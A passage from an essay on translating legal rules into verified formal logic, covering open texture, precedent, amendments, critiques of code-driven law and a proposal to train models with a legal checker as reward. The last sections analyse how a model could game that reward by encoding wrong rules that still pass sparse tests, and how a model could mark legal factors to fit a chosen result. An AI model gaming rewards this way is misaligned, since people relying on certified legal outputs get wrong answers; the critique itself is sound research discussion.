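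*FOL-Proof* (2026) avoids asking a second model. It derives the possible readings of a sentence by a fixed linguistic analysis and certifies a formula if it is equivalent to at least one of them. If the check is inconclusive, it abstains. This could reject the misreading of "unless", since no reasonable analysis produces it. But many people would take the shop's sentence to mean that worn items do not qualify for a refund, which gives a third formula:

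¬Worn(x) ⟷ MustRefund(x)

If the analysis allows both this reading and the weaker one, the shop can't tell from a certificate which one it has. The method also depends on the assumption that people would accept every reading it derives.

LeanGuard's developers had people correct the model's drafts, and this is still the sensible approach for a policy of a few dozen rules. The automatic checks are most useful for finding cases for those people to review.

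### Reasonable care, amended rules and disputed readings

All these methods assume that a sentence has a correct translation. But legal texts often use words such as "reasonable", and it can be unclear how these apply to new cases. Legal philosophers call this open texture. H. L. A. Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles or toy cars is uncertain.

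The traffic monitor replaced an open-ended word with a formula. An engineer can test the formula, but under it a car with a gap of 26.5 metres complies and one with 26.3 does not, regardless of how a judge would take the weather into account. The other option is to leave "reasonable" as a predicate and let a person or a model decide each case, as the travel contract does with hotel ratings. Heydari and Leowald choose this option for constitutional law. To determine whether the US Congress may regulate an activity because of its effect on interstate commerce, courts consider five factors, including whether the activity is economic in nature. In the proposed system, a language model marks each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and gives a reason. The checker confirms that the model has addressed all five in the right order. This would catch an argument that skips a factor, but a model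 can still mark the factors to fit a particular result.

Heydari and Leowald expect the open part of the law to shrink as courts decide more cases. They use John Horty's theory, in which a precedent ranks the reasons on each side. Suppose a court has banned a moped from the park because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. The same two reasons apply to a fast motorized scooter, so the next court has to ban it too. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has weighed yet, so the question stays open.

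This is plausible for areas with many similar cases, but one of their examples shows the difficulty. A US appeals court held that a construction platform was not a vessel, and later treated this precedent as settling the status of a dredge. The Supreme Court then decided that the dredge was a vessel. Until that ruling, a formal version of the precedent would have certified the wrong answer.

Amendments regularly create a similar problem. The encoding of Article 5 shows how easily a formal rule can still reflect an old version of the text. If every formal rule corresponds to one identifiable piece of the source, as with the tax cells, an engineer can find what a change affects. But this doesn't help when a new definition changes the meaning of twenty other clauses without changing their wording.

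People disagree about whether formalization is good for the law. Its proponents argue that it forces people to settle ambiguities they would otherwise overlook, and the examples support this argument. Careful readers can go years without noticing problems like the conflicts Catala reports or the bug in the French benefits software. A solver that presents two readings and a case where they lead to different outcomes is more useful than a general warning that the text is unclear.

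The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt makes the opposing argument, which Sileno (2024) discusses in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*. Under ordinary law, a legislature enacts a text, people interpret it, and courts apply it to cases. Somebody can object at each step. Code combines the steps in "one stroke", because whoever writes the program has already chosen an interpretation and the program applies it at once. This may produce certainty, but not necessarily justice. Sileno adds that legislators sometimes leave a text ambiguous deliberately, to avoid committing to a particular outcome for political reasons. An engineer who resolves such an ambiguity makes a political decision that the legislators did not vote on.

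The coders' disagreement over the Copyright Act strengthens this objection. If experts who share a vocabulary give the same meaning to at most about half of the rules, the meaning of the rest depends on which coder the shop chooses. A proof adds to the problem because "Lean has verified that you are not entitled to a refund" sounds more final than "our clerk thinks you are not entitled to a refund", although both may rest on one person's reading.

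I think the objection is much stronger for laws than for the shop's own policy. The shop wrote the policy, so its lawyer can decide whether worn items qualify and publish the answer. She has no such authority over the GDPR. But she can often formalize a stricter rule than the law requires, for example by asking for explicit consent in every doubtful case, so the shop doesn't need to claim that its reading is correct. This fails when being stricter about one requirement violates another. A self-driving car that keeps an enormous distance will never return to the right lane "as soon as possible", and a shop that refuses every doubtful refund violates the rights of some customers.

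Sileno accepts that formal rules will always be wrong somewhere and concludes that systems should let people appeal automated decisions and let courts overrule the rules behind them. For the shop, this means Ana can take a refused refund to a person who isn't bound by the formal version. If that person finds the rule was wrong, the shop should change it for everyone and look for earlier customers who lost money because of it.

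### Verified law as a training signal

Heydari and Leowald propose also using the checker to train the model. The model writes several formal versions of a legal text in an extension of Catala with operators for obligation and time. A version earns full reward if it passes both the type checker and a set of tests based on legal commentaries and worked examples, partial reward if it passes only the type checker, and no reward otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to produce versions that score well. A refined reward would also depend on whether the program has the same structure as the statute and whether a back-translation matches the source.

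Heydari and Leowald's system has not been tested. They state that they haven't compared it with others, and their examples sketch how it would handle three legal problems. The closest working system, from Quansah and Bonnah's *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), is outside law. It translates English into temporal logic and was trained with rewards from a verifier.

The evidence they cite for feasibility is also weaker than they suggest. In one study, 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid, but valid syntax doesn't show that the code matches the law. They also cite the 99% soundness of Amazon's service, which measures how rarely it approves a wrong answer. The service achieves this partly by approving few answers.

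The main weakness is in the reward, which Heydari and Leowald call "perfect". They say that models can't game it in the relevant sense, because a sound checker never certifies what it can't verify. But they also concede that the formal program might encode the wrong rule. If it does, it will still earn the reward as long as it passes the tests. For the tax forms, where the tests were unusually good, the sample returns reached less than half of the branches. A model under strong pressure to score well would have no reason to get the other branches right.

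Their simplest example, deadlines in German law, illustrates this. They describe a period as ending on the day that corresponds to "the day preceding the trigger". Suppose Ana receives a letter on 10 January that gives her one month to respond. If the trigger is the first day that counts, 11 January, the program correctly sets the deadline at 10 February. If the trigger is the arrival of the letter, the program sets it at 9 February, one day too early. The proposed checker verifies that a deadline never falls before the trigger and that moving it past a weekend never makes it earlier. Both versions of the program meet these conditions, so they receive different rewards only if somebody has added a test with the right date.
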